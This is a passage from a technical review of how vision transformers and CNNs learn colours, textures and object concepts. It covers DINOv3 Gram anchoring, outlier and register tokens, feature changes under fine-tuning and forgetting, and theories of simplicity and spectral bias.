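Sunagad and colleagues tested checkpoints of three complete DINOv2 models from epoch 10 onward. In the largest model, the share of points matched correctly between views of the same object rose from 57.7% at step 12,000 to about 77% by step 100,000. They used these results to choose a model size. They did not examine which ability came first or measure colours or textures.

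Switching a component on or off partway through training would reveal more about when concepts emerge. DINOv3 did this for the practical reason that the model's patch tokens had deteriorated.

### Patch tokens can get worse during training

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters for a million steps of 4,096 images each, using both the DINO and iBOT losses. A linear probe on the CLS token became steadily better at classifying images. But the score of a linear probe that segmented objects from patch tokens peaked at about step 200,000 and later fell below its early level. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate can't explain the decline.

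At step 200,000, a patch mostly resembled other patches of the same object. By step 600,000, it also resembled many unrelated patches. Patch tokens had also become more similar to the CLS token. Siméoni and colleagues think the global DINO loss gradually dominates the local iBOT loss.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a loss that compares the student with an earlier checkpoint:

loss = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

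X_S contains the student's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains those of the earlier checkpoint. The products X_S X_Sᵀ and X_G X_Gᵀ are tables of similarities between all pairs of patches. Suppose the similarity between a dog's ear and the grass rises from 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint to 0.5 in the student. The pair appears twice in each table, so it adds 2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.32 to the loss. The tokens can change without adding to the loss as long as their similarities stay the same.

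Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within 10,000 steps. In their best version, the segmentation score on the ADE20K dataset rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Reference checkpoints from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 was worse. The fast recovery suggests that the network had kept much of the information it needed to separate regions, although the earlier checkpoint also supplied some guidance.

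In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained ViTs of four sizes on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs, with and without iBOT. They cut out a tenth of a photograph, enlarged it, and checked whether the enlarged crop's patches were most similar to patches from the corresponding region of the original.

In the base-size ViT, iBOT lowered the share of correct matches from about 42% to 25%. The score with iBOT peaked early and then declined, while without iBOT it generally improved or levelled off. iBOT's patch loss caused the decline in this model, so a dominant global loss can't be the whole explanation. In the two larger sizes, iBOT improved matching by 3 to 4 points. Sunagad and colleagues tested removing iBOT only in a ViT-L, so their finding that iBOT improves part matching may not hold for smaller models.

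Size may not be the only reason for this difference. Weng and colleagues gave each block 0.9 times the learning rate of the block after it, so the last block's learning rate was about 3 times the first block's in the 12-block models, but about 26 times in the 32-block model. They also trained each model only once.

The effect of Gram anchoring also varied with the reference model and the size of the ViT. In the base-size ViT, it raised correct matches from 25% to 30% when the reference was an earlier checkpoint trained with iBOT, and to 41% when the reference was one trained without iBOT. In the ViT-L, neither reference consistently improved matching. Weng and colleagues suggest that the method preserves whatever its reference model is good at, rather than local information in general.

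Yu and colleagues offer another reason why some large models have poor patch tokens. They found that position strongly affected the tokens of DINOv3's ViT-L version, especially at the edges of the image, and say this may explain why it segmented images worse than the base-size version.

### Colour and texture in the deepest blocks

Weng and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could recover each patch's appearance from its token. The probes predicted simple properties, including average colour, edge directions and fine texture. This is unusually direct evidence about how self-supervised ViTs represent colour and texture during training.

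In the small and base-size models, iBOT had little effect on how readable these properties were, though average colour became slightly easier to read in the last block. In ViT-L and the still larger ViT-H, all the properties were harder to read in the last block with iBOT than without it, and this gap emerged during training. Better matching in the larger models therefore coincided with less readable colour and texture.

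Average colour was easy to decode from the deep blocks of a base-size MAE, as expected from its training task, but this model had a different training budget from the others.

A lower probe score doesn't mean the colour information is gone, and the experiment doesn't show whether colours emerged before classes. Weng and colleagues also measured class accuracy during training, so testing the untrained networks as well would let them compare when colours and classes became readable.

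### Outlier tokens and registers

Large ViTs can also develop a few patch tokens with unusually large norms (lengths as vectors). In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of patch tokens in a 40-block DINOv2 had norms roughly ten times as large as the others'. These outliers appeared only after a third of training and became distinct at around block 15. Few other studies have measured emergence both across layers and over training.

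The outliers mostly appeared on plain backgrounds, where patches resemble their neighbours. Linear probes showed that they contained less information about their own patch but more about the whole picture:

| Test | Ordinary patch tokens | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Error in rebuilding the patch's pixels | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Identifying the type of aircraft in the picture | 17.1% | 79.1% |

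Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained ViTs reuse uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole picture, so they added register tokens for this purpose. Models trained with registers had no outliers. Training a DINOv2 ViT-L with registers raised the success rate of a method that finds objects without labels from 35% to 55% on one dataset.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) revised parts of this explanation. It traced the outliers to a small set of neurons. Editing these neurons' activations can move the outliers to any token, including an extra one added after training. Models can therefore benefit from registers without retraining, and the outliers don't have to be on plain backgrounds.

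Registers may not simply take over the outliers' role either. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compared sparse features of register and outlier tokens in DINOv2. Register features grouped images by meaning, while outlier features grouped them more by structure and texture. Removing register features also disrupted the model's representations more than removing outlier features did.

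How common outliers are depends partly on how researchers define them. Darcet and colleagues chose a cut-off between two clearly separate groups of norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. By that definition, every model has outliers, even if its norms form a single group.

Outlier tokens can mislead studies that locate concepts by looking at patch tokens. A patch of empty sky may activate a feature for aircraft because its token has stored information about the whole picture. Among the DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in ViT-L and larger sizes, so the base-size DINOv2 whose neurons Dorszewski and colleagues labelled probably didn't have this problem. But Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in base-size models trained with labels or text.

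## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a new, usually narrower task. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned ViTs to recognise birds or blood cells, the late blocks had fewer distinct neuron labels afterwards, and the labels shifted towards categories that seem useful for the new task. They describe some concepts as forgotten, but a model can still represent a concept when no neuron carries its label any more. Studies that follow features rather than single neurons suggest that the model keeps many of the concepts that appear lost, although some features do seem to weaken.

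### Birds and blood cells

Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of their four ViTs (all but the MAE) and the ResNet50 on two datasets. One contains photographs of 200 bird species, which resemble pictures the models had already been trained on. The other contains microscope images of eight types of blood cell, which look very different.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on blood cells |
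|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 84% | 99% |
| DINOv2 | 87% | 99% |
| CLIP | 80% | 98% |
| ResNet50 | 76% | 98% |

They then labelled the neurons again with CLIP-Dissect. On average across the three ViTs, fine-tuning on blood cells increased the shares of colours and textures and reduced those of organisms, objects and activities. Fine-tuning on birds also increased the share of colours, but the share of textures stayed about the same and that of organisms rose surprisingly little.

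The models varied widely around that small average gain. After fine-tuning on birds, CLIP's late blocks shifted strongly towards natural elements and organisms, while DINOv2 and the supervised ViT hardly changed. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that those two could already tell birds apart, so CLIP had more to learn. Learning rate doesn't explain the difference better, since DINOv2 was fine-tuned at the same rate as CLIP and the supervised ViT at ten times that rate. On blood cells, however, DINOv2's labels shifted a lot towards colours and textures.

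The labelling method may have affected these results. The probe images were still everyday photographs, so a neuron that had learned to detect the dark purple nucleus of a cell might get the label "purple". The word list is also too coarse for 200 bird species. If several neurons learned to detect different species of gull, they could all get the label "gull", and the number of distinct labels would fall even though the model now made finer distinctions.

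If the gain in colour neurons is real, it came after the models had learned objects and classes. Colours can therefore become more prominent late in training, even though they appear in earlier layers than objects and classes.

### How a label can disappear

If a neuron has the label "violin" before fine-tuning on blood cells but not afterwards, it may have started to respond to something else. It may also have lost the label because other neurons' scores rose, which raised the threshold, the average score in the layer, above the neuron's own score. Dorszewski and colleagues report that a fixed threshold gives the same fine-tuning results, so the change in threshold is probably not the main reason neurons lose their labels.

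The concept may also have moved to a combination of neurons. Suppose violins originally activate only neuron 1, in the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning rotates this direction to (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron now responds to violins less strongly than neuron 1 did and may also respond to other things, so neither gets the label "violin". Yet the combination 0.7 × neuron 1 + 0.7 × neuron 2 still has a response of 0.98 to a violin, close to the original response of 1.

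Linear probes can show whether a model retains information about an old task after fine-tuning. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy on the old task after the model learns a new one, with a new probe fitted to the updated model. If the old classifier fails but the new probe succeeds, the information is still there. Researchers could apply the same test to concepts by fitting a probe for violins, or for green, to each block before and after fine-tuning.

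### Old concepts, new connections

A model can learn a new task without changing its concepts much. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a base-size CLIP model adapted with MaPLe. This method freezes CLIP's weights and trains a few extra tokens, which enter the image and text networks alongside the ordinary ones. For each of 11 datasets, they trained on a few examples from half of the classes.

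They trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on block 11 of the original CLIP and used it for both versions of the model. For each class, they then counted how many latents were highly active before and after adaptation. These are the averages for the classes used in training, on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Latents kept | Latents dropped | Latents gained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56% → 88% |
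| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 70% → 74% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53% → 75% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 43% → 73% |

On flower images, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points with practically the same latents. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. In support of this, when they kept only each class's most active latents, the adapted model classified better than the original with the same number of latents. The main exception was satellite images, which differ most from ordinary photographs. There, adaptation activated several latents for each class that had not been prominent before.

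Accuracy can also fall while the concepts stay, so a drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has lost a concept. On the car models left out of training, accuracy fell from 66% to 61%, but the highly active latents barely changed.

MaPLe can't permanently destroy a concept, because removing the extra tokens restores the original model. An SAE trained on the original CLIP also detects old concepts better than new ones. Lim and colleagues chose MaPLe so that one SAE would fit both the original and adapted models, and they left full fine-tuning to future work.

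### When all the weights can change

Full fine-tuning changes CLIP's output much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image network of a base-size CLIP on ImageNet. They trained an SAE on the original model's output and applied it to several fine-tuned versions.

| Version of the model | CKA with the original | Variance the SAE fails to explain | Overlap with original features |
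|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change in the output | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on new SAE features | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The table doesn't establish Morelli and colleagues' claim that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts. An unexplained variance above 1 means the SAE does worse than a constant guess that ignores the picture. Its latents therefore no longer describe this model well, and a feature that had only rotated would also seem to be missing. The low CKA score does show that more than a rotation took place, but strong new features can lower CKA even if the old ones survive.

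Most of this change seems to have been unnecessary, since the versions with penalties reached almost 83% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with a published 81% for ordinary fine-tuning. In one example, the original model classified a pirate ship as a schooner. In the version with a penalty on new features, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate ship feature had become stronger. This penalty favours reweighting old features by design, so the example shows that reweighting can work, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning relies on it.

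Evidence from the weights suggests smaller changes. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on birds, flowers and pets. For each attention head in the last four blocks, they analysed the matrix that determines what information the head passes on. The main output directions of these matrices hardly changed, and most of the small differences pointed towards concepts from the new task, such as particular kinds of bird.

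Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights a stable set of features. That may be true of attention, but they did not analyse the MLPs, where Dorszewski and colleagues saw CLIP's labels shift on the same bird dataset. Small changes in many weights can also add up to a large change in the activations. ImageNet is much bigger than the other three datasets, which could be another reason Morelli and colleagues found a larger change.

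### Fading, overlap and misreading

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate three ways in which a model can lose the use of a feature. The feature's direction can become shorter (fading), it can rotate towards other features (overlap), or it can change in a way that the later layers don't adjust to (readout misalignment). They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i by its allocated capacity:

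Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the feature's unnormalised vector, and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i itself. Suppose a layer has two features of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The capacity of each is 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09) = 0.41. If both lengths stay at 1 but the similarity rises to 0.9, the capacity of each falls to 0.55. A feature that overlaps with no others keeps a capacity of 1 as it fades, and a later layer can amplify it.

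They also worked out which features are at risk, using a simplified model with one layer of features and a linear readout w. On average, a training step on a new task changes feature i by

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ sᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where η is the learning rate, γⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, sᵢⱼ is how strongly features i and j are active together, and βᵢ is how well feature i predicts the new labels. If the new images never activate feature i, then sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and the feature doesn't change.

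This reasoning is incomplete for deep networks, where training on blood cells can affect a violin feature that they don't activate. The violin feature depends on earlier features, such as edges and colours, which blood cells do activate. When Masip and colleagues added more layers to the simplified model, some forgetting occurred even between tasks that shared no features.

Forgetting was greatest when old features were active in the new task but didn't help with it. When the features played the same role in both tasks, performance on the old task still fell by 21%, but it barely fell when measured with a newly fitted probe. The features had become stronger, so the old readout no longer decoded them correctly.

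### Following features across five tasks

Masip and colleagues then trained a small six-block ViT on five two-class tasks in turn: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. Each task had its own classifier. They compared the five resulting checkpoints with a crosscoder, which let them follow each feature's length and direction, and looked at the five most important features for each task.

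Accuracy on old tasks fell as the ViT learned new ones. In the last block, the important features did not overlap much more than before, but they faded, meaning their directions became shorter. To test whether accuracy fell because the old classifiers no longer matched the features' directions, Masip and colleagues built new classifiers from the current directions. This restored accuracy on dogs and trucks but barely helped with the other old tasks, so they conclude that fading was the main cause. When all ten classes shared one classifier, overlap seemed to matter more.

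This is the most direct evidence that features in a ViT can weaken, but it doesn't prove they were lost. The new classifiers were fixed combinations of feature directions, and a probe trained on the old images might have done better. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty also favours short directions, which could exaggerate fading. Some of the weakened features may not have represented the animals or vehicles, since several of the most important ones for dogs and trucks seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary.

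In earlier blocks, by contrast, features became stronger and gained capacity as the ViT learned new tasks. In one case, a feature for flat surfaces faded in the last block, while a similar feature became important in a middle block. Someone who looked only at the last block would have counted this feature as forgotten. This change resembles the movement towards earlier blocks in ViT-Tiny, although it is only one example.

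### Recovering hidden features

*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether missing features could be recovered in ResNet-18, a CNN. The researchers trained an SAE on the network after its first task. After a later task, they used images from the first task to fit a linear map from the network's new activations to its old ones, then applied the original SAE to the mapped activations. If a feature had only rotated, the map would rotate it back.

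In one experiment, ordinary training on five new classes lowered accuracy on the first five from 93% to 67%. The map recovered a large share of the many features that seemed to have disappeared, along with most of the accuracy that linear probes had lost. Recovery was best when the training method also kept the network's outputs close to its old ones. With ordinary training on ten tasks in a row, features gradually became harder to recover.

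Filus and colleagues found no feature that was completely lost, but they defined loss very narrowly. A feature counted as lost only if the map didn't recover it and a classifier trained to detect it had an F1 score of exactly zero, meaning the classifier never correctly detected the feature. For a feature that is active on a tenth of the images, guessing by coin flip would score about 0.17. The partial recovery is more convincing, although a comparison with a network that had never learned the first task would be useful, since that network might also contain some of these features.

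Recovering a feature after fine-tuning requires images from the old task, which are no longer in the network's training data. A feature that is still present but hidden may be no more useful to the network's original classifier than one that has been lost.

### What happens between the snapshots

Dorszewski and colleagues compared each model only before and after fine-tuning. If "violin" disappeared, it may have gone in the first hundred steps or faded slowly over thousands. The neuron that responded to it may have switched directly to "purple" or responded to several other things first. Some concepts may also have disappeared and returned during fine-tuning, which this comparison can't detect.

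The five checkpoints from the small ViT give more detail, but each comes from the end of a task. Masip and colleagues suggest following features more closely around the switch from one task to the next. Training on the birds and blood cells lasted at most 10,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint every few hundred steps would be easy. Labelling neurons and fitting probes at each checkpoint would show whether a concept's label disappears before or after the information about that concept, or whether the information remains. Even then, fine-tuning couldn't show whether a ViT learns colours or classes first, because it starts from a model that has already learned both.

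## Theory and controlled data on the order of learning

Theory can suggest why any network would learn some things before others. Networks simple enough to solve exactly learn strong patterns before weak ones, and broad categories often form the strongest patterns. Experiments with synthetic and altered images show that CNNs and ViTs both rely at first on simple statistics, such as the average colour of each class, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. This bias makes it more plausible that any architecture would learn colours before classes, but a simple statistic is not a concept, and some of the theories predict a different order.

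### Why broad categories can come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a very simple network learns the properties of things. The network receives an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties ŷ, such as being able to fly:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices. The network is called linear because there is no non-linear function between them.

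In an invented example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals share four properties, the two plants share four others, and each item has one property of its own, which makes 12 in all. Training builds up distinctions between the items, each with a strength s that measures how much of the data it explains. Formally, s is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between items and properties. The distinction between animals and plants affects all 12 properties, while the one between the canary and the salmon affects only two. On a suitable scale, their strengths are 3 and 1.

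If a distinction has a small strength a₀ in the network before training, its strength at time t is

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the distinction:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, this is τ/6 × ln 2,999 = 1.33τ for animals and plants, and τ/2 × ln 999 = 3.45τ for the canary and the salmon.

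| Distinction | Strength | Half learned with two matrices | Half learned with one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | 3 | 1.33τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary and salmon | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |

The last column shows that the order depends on having more than one layer. With two matrices, the updates to each are proportional to the weights in the other, so a distinction that the network has barely learned grows slowly at first and then accelerates. The stronger the distinction is in the data, the sooner it accelerates. A single matrix lacks this feedback, and all its distinctions develop at the same pace.

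Between 1.33τ and 3.45τ, the network has largely separated animals from plants but not the canary from the salmon. Its prediction that salmon can fly therefore rises at first and falls later, even though nothing in the data indicates that they can.

Whether a network learns broad categories first depends on the structure of the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that it does when the data have a tree-like structure, in which items on nearby branches share more properties. They also constructed data in which intermediate categories, such as birds, were the strongest, and other data in which the most specific categories were. In each case, the network learns the strongest categories first.

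The theory also supports "colours first" less than one might expect. Saxe and colleagues give blue things as an example of a category less coherent than dogs, since blue things share little besides their colour. In their theory, networks learn coherent categories faster, so a network that learns the properties of things should learn "dog" before "blue". An image model differs because its input already contains the colours.

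Such a head start can matter more than the strength of a pattern. If the distinction between the canary and the salmon started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the network would half learn it at 1.10τ, before it half learned the distinction between animals and plants. The formula assumes that all the starting weights are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A random network also probably passes on colour better than most other properties.

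There is little direct evidence from photographs on whether ViTs learn broad categories first. ViT-Tiny had class-specific features but no superclass features at epoch 1, though the test for superclasses was narrow. A better test would be to look at the mistakes a ViT makes at each checkpoint. If broad categories come first, an early model should often mistake a beagle for another breed of dog but rarely for a lorry.

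### Simple patterns first in networks with attention

A linear network has no attention, so its behaviour may not carry over to a ViT. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) develops a theory that also covers convolutional and attention-based networks. The theory describes training that moves from one saddle point to another. Near a saddle point, the loss is almost flat but not at its lowest, so learning slows before the next improvement.

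In this theory, a solution is simple if the network can express it with few units, which may be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. The theory makes it less likely that attention removes simplicity bias, but it doesn't predict which concepts the network learns first. By this definition, one head that gathers patches of a similar colour is as simple as one head that links a dog's ears to its nose.

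Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on text in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made copies of a collection of Wikipedia articles, each preserving only the interactions among tokens (words or pieces of words) in small groups, up to a chosen size. A four-block transformer trained on the real text did about equally well on all the copies for about the first 20 epochs. Its loss on the simplest copies stopped improving after about 60 epochs, while its loss on the most complex copy kept falling.

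They also studied a simplified form of attention whose weights don't depend on the input. With n layers, it can capture interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so one layer can handle pairs, two layers triples, and three layers groups of five. When they trained a three-layer model on data with interactions among four tokens, the model first learned the best approximation using pairs, then the best one using triples, and then the full pattern.

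The layers became active in the opposite order to the flow of information. The last one changed first, then the middle one, then the first. A two-layer version shows why. Leaving out some indices, its prediction is

prediction = Σⱼ bⱼ · (xⱼ + (Σₖ aⱼₖxₖ)²)

where the a's are the weights of the first layer, the b's are those of the last, and the x's are the tokens. The xⱼ on its own comes from the residual connection, which lets the last layer learn from the tokens directly. The updates to the first layer are proportional to the b's and also to the a's themselves, so if all the weights start near zero, the first layer hardly moves until the last one has grown.

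This model learns the simplest patterns first but learns them in its last layer, so the two meanings of emergence do not match at all. The result also bears on ViT-Tiny, whose deep blocks settled before its early ones. Rende and colleagues report one initial learning rate for the whole model, so a network can start learning in its last layer even when its early layers do not have lower learning rates. This makes it a little more likely that unequal learning rates were not the only cause of the order in ViT-Tiny. The comparison is loose, though, because the toy model processes artificial sequences and shows which layer starts to change first, not which one settles first.

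### Copies of CIFAR-10 with only means and covariances

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested simplicity bias on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They proposed a "distributional simplicity bias", which concerns the statistics of the training data. The simplest statistic of a class is its mean, the average of all its pictures. Next is its covariance, which describes how each pair of pixel values varies together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixel values at once.

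For each of the ten classes, the researchers calculated the mean and covariance of the images, then drew random images from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same mean and covariance. The random images match the class in no other way, so a person can't recognise anything in them. The researchers also used two more realistic copies of the dataset, made with image generators.

They then trained a ResNet18 on each copy, starting from the same weights, and tested it on real photographs throughout training. As long as a network trained on a copy scores as well as one trained on real photographs, the extra information in the real photographs isn't yet helping.

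| Training images | What they preserve | How long the ResNet18 kept up |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 steps |
| Samples from a generative adversarial network | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 steps |
| Samples from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics, more accurately | About 2,000 steps |

They found the same order in a ViT, two other CNNs and a small fully connected network. This is the most direct evidence that ViTs and CNNs share the bias.

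Refinetti and colleagues explain the order with a perceptron, a network with a single neuron that separates two classes. Early in training, its weights w point along the difference m between the two class means. Later, they also take account of the covariance C within the classes:

at first: w ∝ m

later: w ∝ C⁻¹m

Suppose pictures of frogs are on average 1 unit greener and 1 unit darker than pictures of ships, and that within each class greenness and brightness are uncorrelated but brightness has four times the variance. The neuron first gives the two equal weight, (1, 1), and then moves towards (1, 0.25), because brightness is less reliable. Higher-order statistics start to affect the weights only after that.

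The Gaussian stage is very short. At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of an epoch, in a run of 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the deeper networks did better on real photographs than on Gaussian copies from very early in training. Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to future work.

### Dogs with the colours of goldfish

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real photographs and testing them on altered or synthetic ones. They mainly used ConvNeXt V2, a CNN, and Swin Transformer V2, whose attention is more local than a standard ViT's because it works within small windows of the image. They also trained RegNet-Y, another CNN, with a different optimiser.

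In one test, they gave pictures of one class the pixel mean, or the mean and covariance, of another class, while changing the pictures as little as possible. A picture of a Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of goldfish still clearly shows a dog, but its fur has a reddish tint and the grass is a darker green. If a network relies on these simple statistics, it should classify the dog as a goldfish.

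Early in training on CIFAR-10, between roughly 16 and 4,096 steps, all the networks assigned pictures with altered pixel statistics to the new class more often than the 10% expected by chance, with a peak at about 512 steps. When the covariance was changed too, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the pictures to the new class after 1,024 steps. By the end of training, the change mostly no longer misled the networks. Network size made little difference.

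In the other test, the networks classified synthetic images that matched a class only in its simple statistics. Accuracy peaked first on images that preserved only the distribution of each pixel's values. It peaked later and higher on images that also preserved the covariance between pixels. On some datasets, a few networks were more accurate early in training on images made of independent random pixels than on real photographs.

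Belrose and colleagues offer a general reason for this order. For a single input value x with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ) · E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ) · E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

Each term depends on a higher-order statistic than the one before. If x lies between 0 and 1, the powers of x − μ shrink from term to term while the divisors grow, so the later terms contribute little at first unless the network starts with very large higher derivatives. During training, the network can increase those derivatives where this helps. The argument is informal, but it uses nothing specific to CNNs or transformers.

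### From an average colour to the concept "green"

The goldfish experiment suggests that colour has a strong influence early in training. But a class mean contains a separate average for each position in the picture. A network can learn that frog pictures tend to be green in the lower half without having any feature that responds to green wherever it appears. CLIP-Dissect might not find a "green" neuron in such a network.

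Simple statistics can describe shape as well as colour. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are centred, so the average image of a zero is a ring. Belrose and colleagues generated recognisable digits from the means and covariances alone. A network trained on MNIST could therefore learn shapes in the first stage of learning.

Edges pose the opposite problem. They are among the first concepts to appear across layers, but sharp edges depend on higher-order statistics. Random images with the same covariance as photographs look more like coloured clouds, without sharp outlines. A network could still develop edge detectors early, as the large CLIP model did, and make full use of them only later.

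The experiments also measure only the features a network uses to classify images, and it may represent others. Refinetti and colleagues repeated their test with a ResNet18 that had already learned ImageNet. It went through the same stages on CIFAR-10, only faster, although it must already have had features for objects and animals. The early reliance on means and covariances therefore doesn't show that a network has only simple features at that point.

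These stages are short, which may explain why studies of features have missed them. In Belrose and colleagues' experiments, the influence of altered pixel statistics had largely passed after about 4,000 steps, or half a million images counting repeats. Järve and colleagues' first checkpoint, at the end of epoch 1, comes after 1.3 million images. If a ViT goes through a similar stage on ImageNet, that stage may be mostly over by then. Seeing colours emerge probably requires checkpoints from within the first epoch.

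### Coarse patterns before fine ones

Another form of simplicity bias is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). According to *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026), learning speed is roughly proportional to 1/k for frequency k, so a pattern eight times as fine takes about eight times as long to learn. In the paper's example, a small fully connected network was trained to generate images made of one low and one high frequency. It learned the low frequency quickly but never properly learned the high one.

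If this applied to concepts, a network would learn large areas of colour and rough silhouettes before fine textures. That differs from the order across layers, where textures come before objects. The prediction also concerns networks that generate images. In a classifier, spectral bias concerns how quickly the output changes with the input, and a classifier could detect fine fabric with an output that changes quite smoothly.

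Spectral bias also depends on architecture. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) compared networks that learned to generate photographs of faces. A convolutional network learned the strong and weak patterns of variation in the data at almost the same time, and its early samples showed small coherent patches instead of the outline of a face. The paper concludes that this network had essentially no spectral bias. Convolution can therefore remove an order of learning that appears in fully connected networks.

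What happens in ViTs is less clear. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) lists the question as open and suggests that ViTs may have a weaker spectral bias than CNNs because they can process the whole image at once. A comparison of trained models suggests the opposite. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) gradually replaced one frequency band of a picture with that of another picture and measured how much the class scores of fine-tuned CLIP models changed. A base-size ViT was 3.2 times as sensitive to low frequencies as to high ones, compared with 1.6 times for a ResNet-50 and 0.6 times for a ResNet-101.

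One reason may be that attention averages over patches. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention weakens high frequencies layer by layer. Neither result shows what a ViT learns first, because both concern how a model behaves rather than how it changes during training. Low frequencies were also less informative than high ones for CIFAR-10 in experiments cited by *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026).

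### Shape and texture during training

If textures come before objects in training as they do across layers, a network should depend on texture first and on shape later. Islam and colleagues looked for this pattern at 18 checkpoints of a ResNet50, using pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. A neuron that responds similarly to both images of a same-shape pair probably encodes shape. The method combines the correlations of all the neurons into an estimated share for shape and another for texture, as explained in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025), which also uses it.

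During training on ImageNet, the estimate for texture fell, while the one for shape rose only slightly. The network was most sensitive to texture when training began, and part of that sensitivity may have come from its random weights. The fall may therefore only partly reflect a shift away from texture features the network had learned.

A network's decisions can develop differently from its neurons. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Throughout training, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the texture's class more often than the shape's, with about 43% of its choices following shape.

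The same study also changed the training images over time to imitate how a child's vision develops. With this treatment, the networks preferred shape from very early in training. Shuffling the stages reduced the effect, so their order mattered. The treatment also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including ViTs. Whether a network relies on shape or texture early in training therefore depends partly on how researchers prepare the data.

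Trained ViTs seem to rely on shape more than trained CNNs do. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that ViTs have a much stronger shape bias than CNNs, close to that of humans. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that probes on several ViTs could still separate objects from their backgrounds after the textures were randomised. This held for models trained with labels, without labels and with text.

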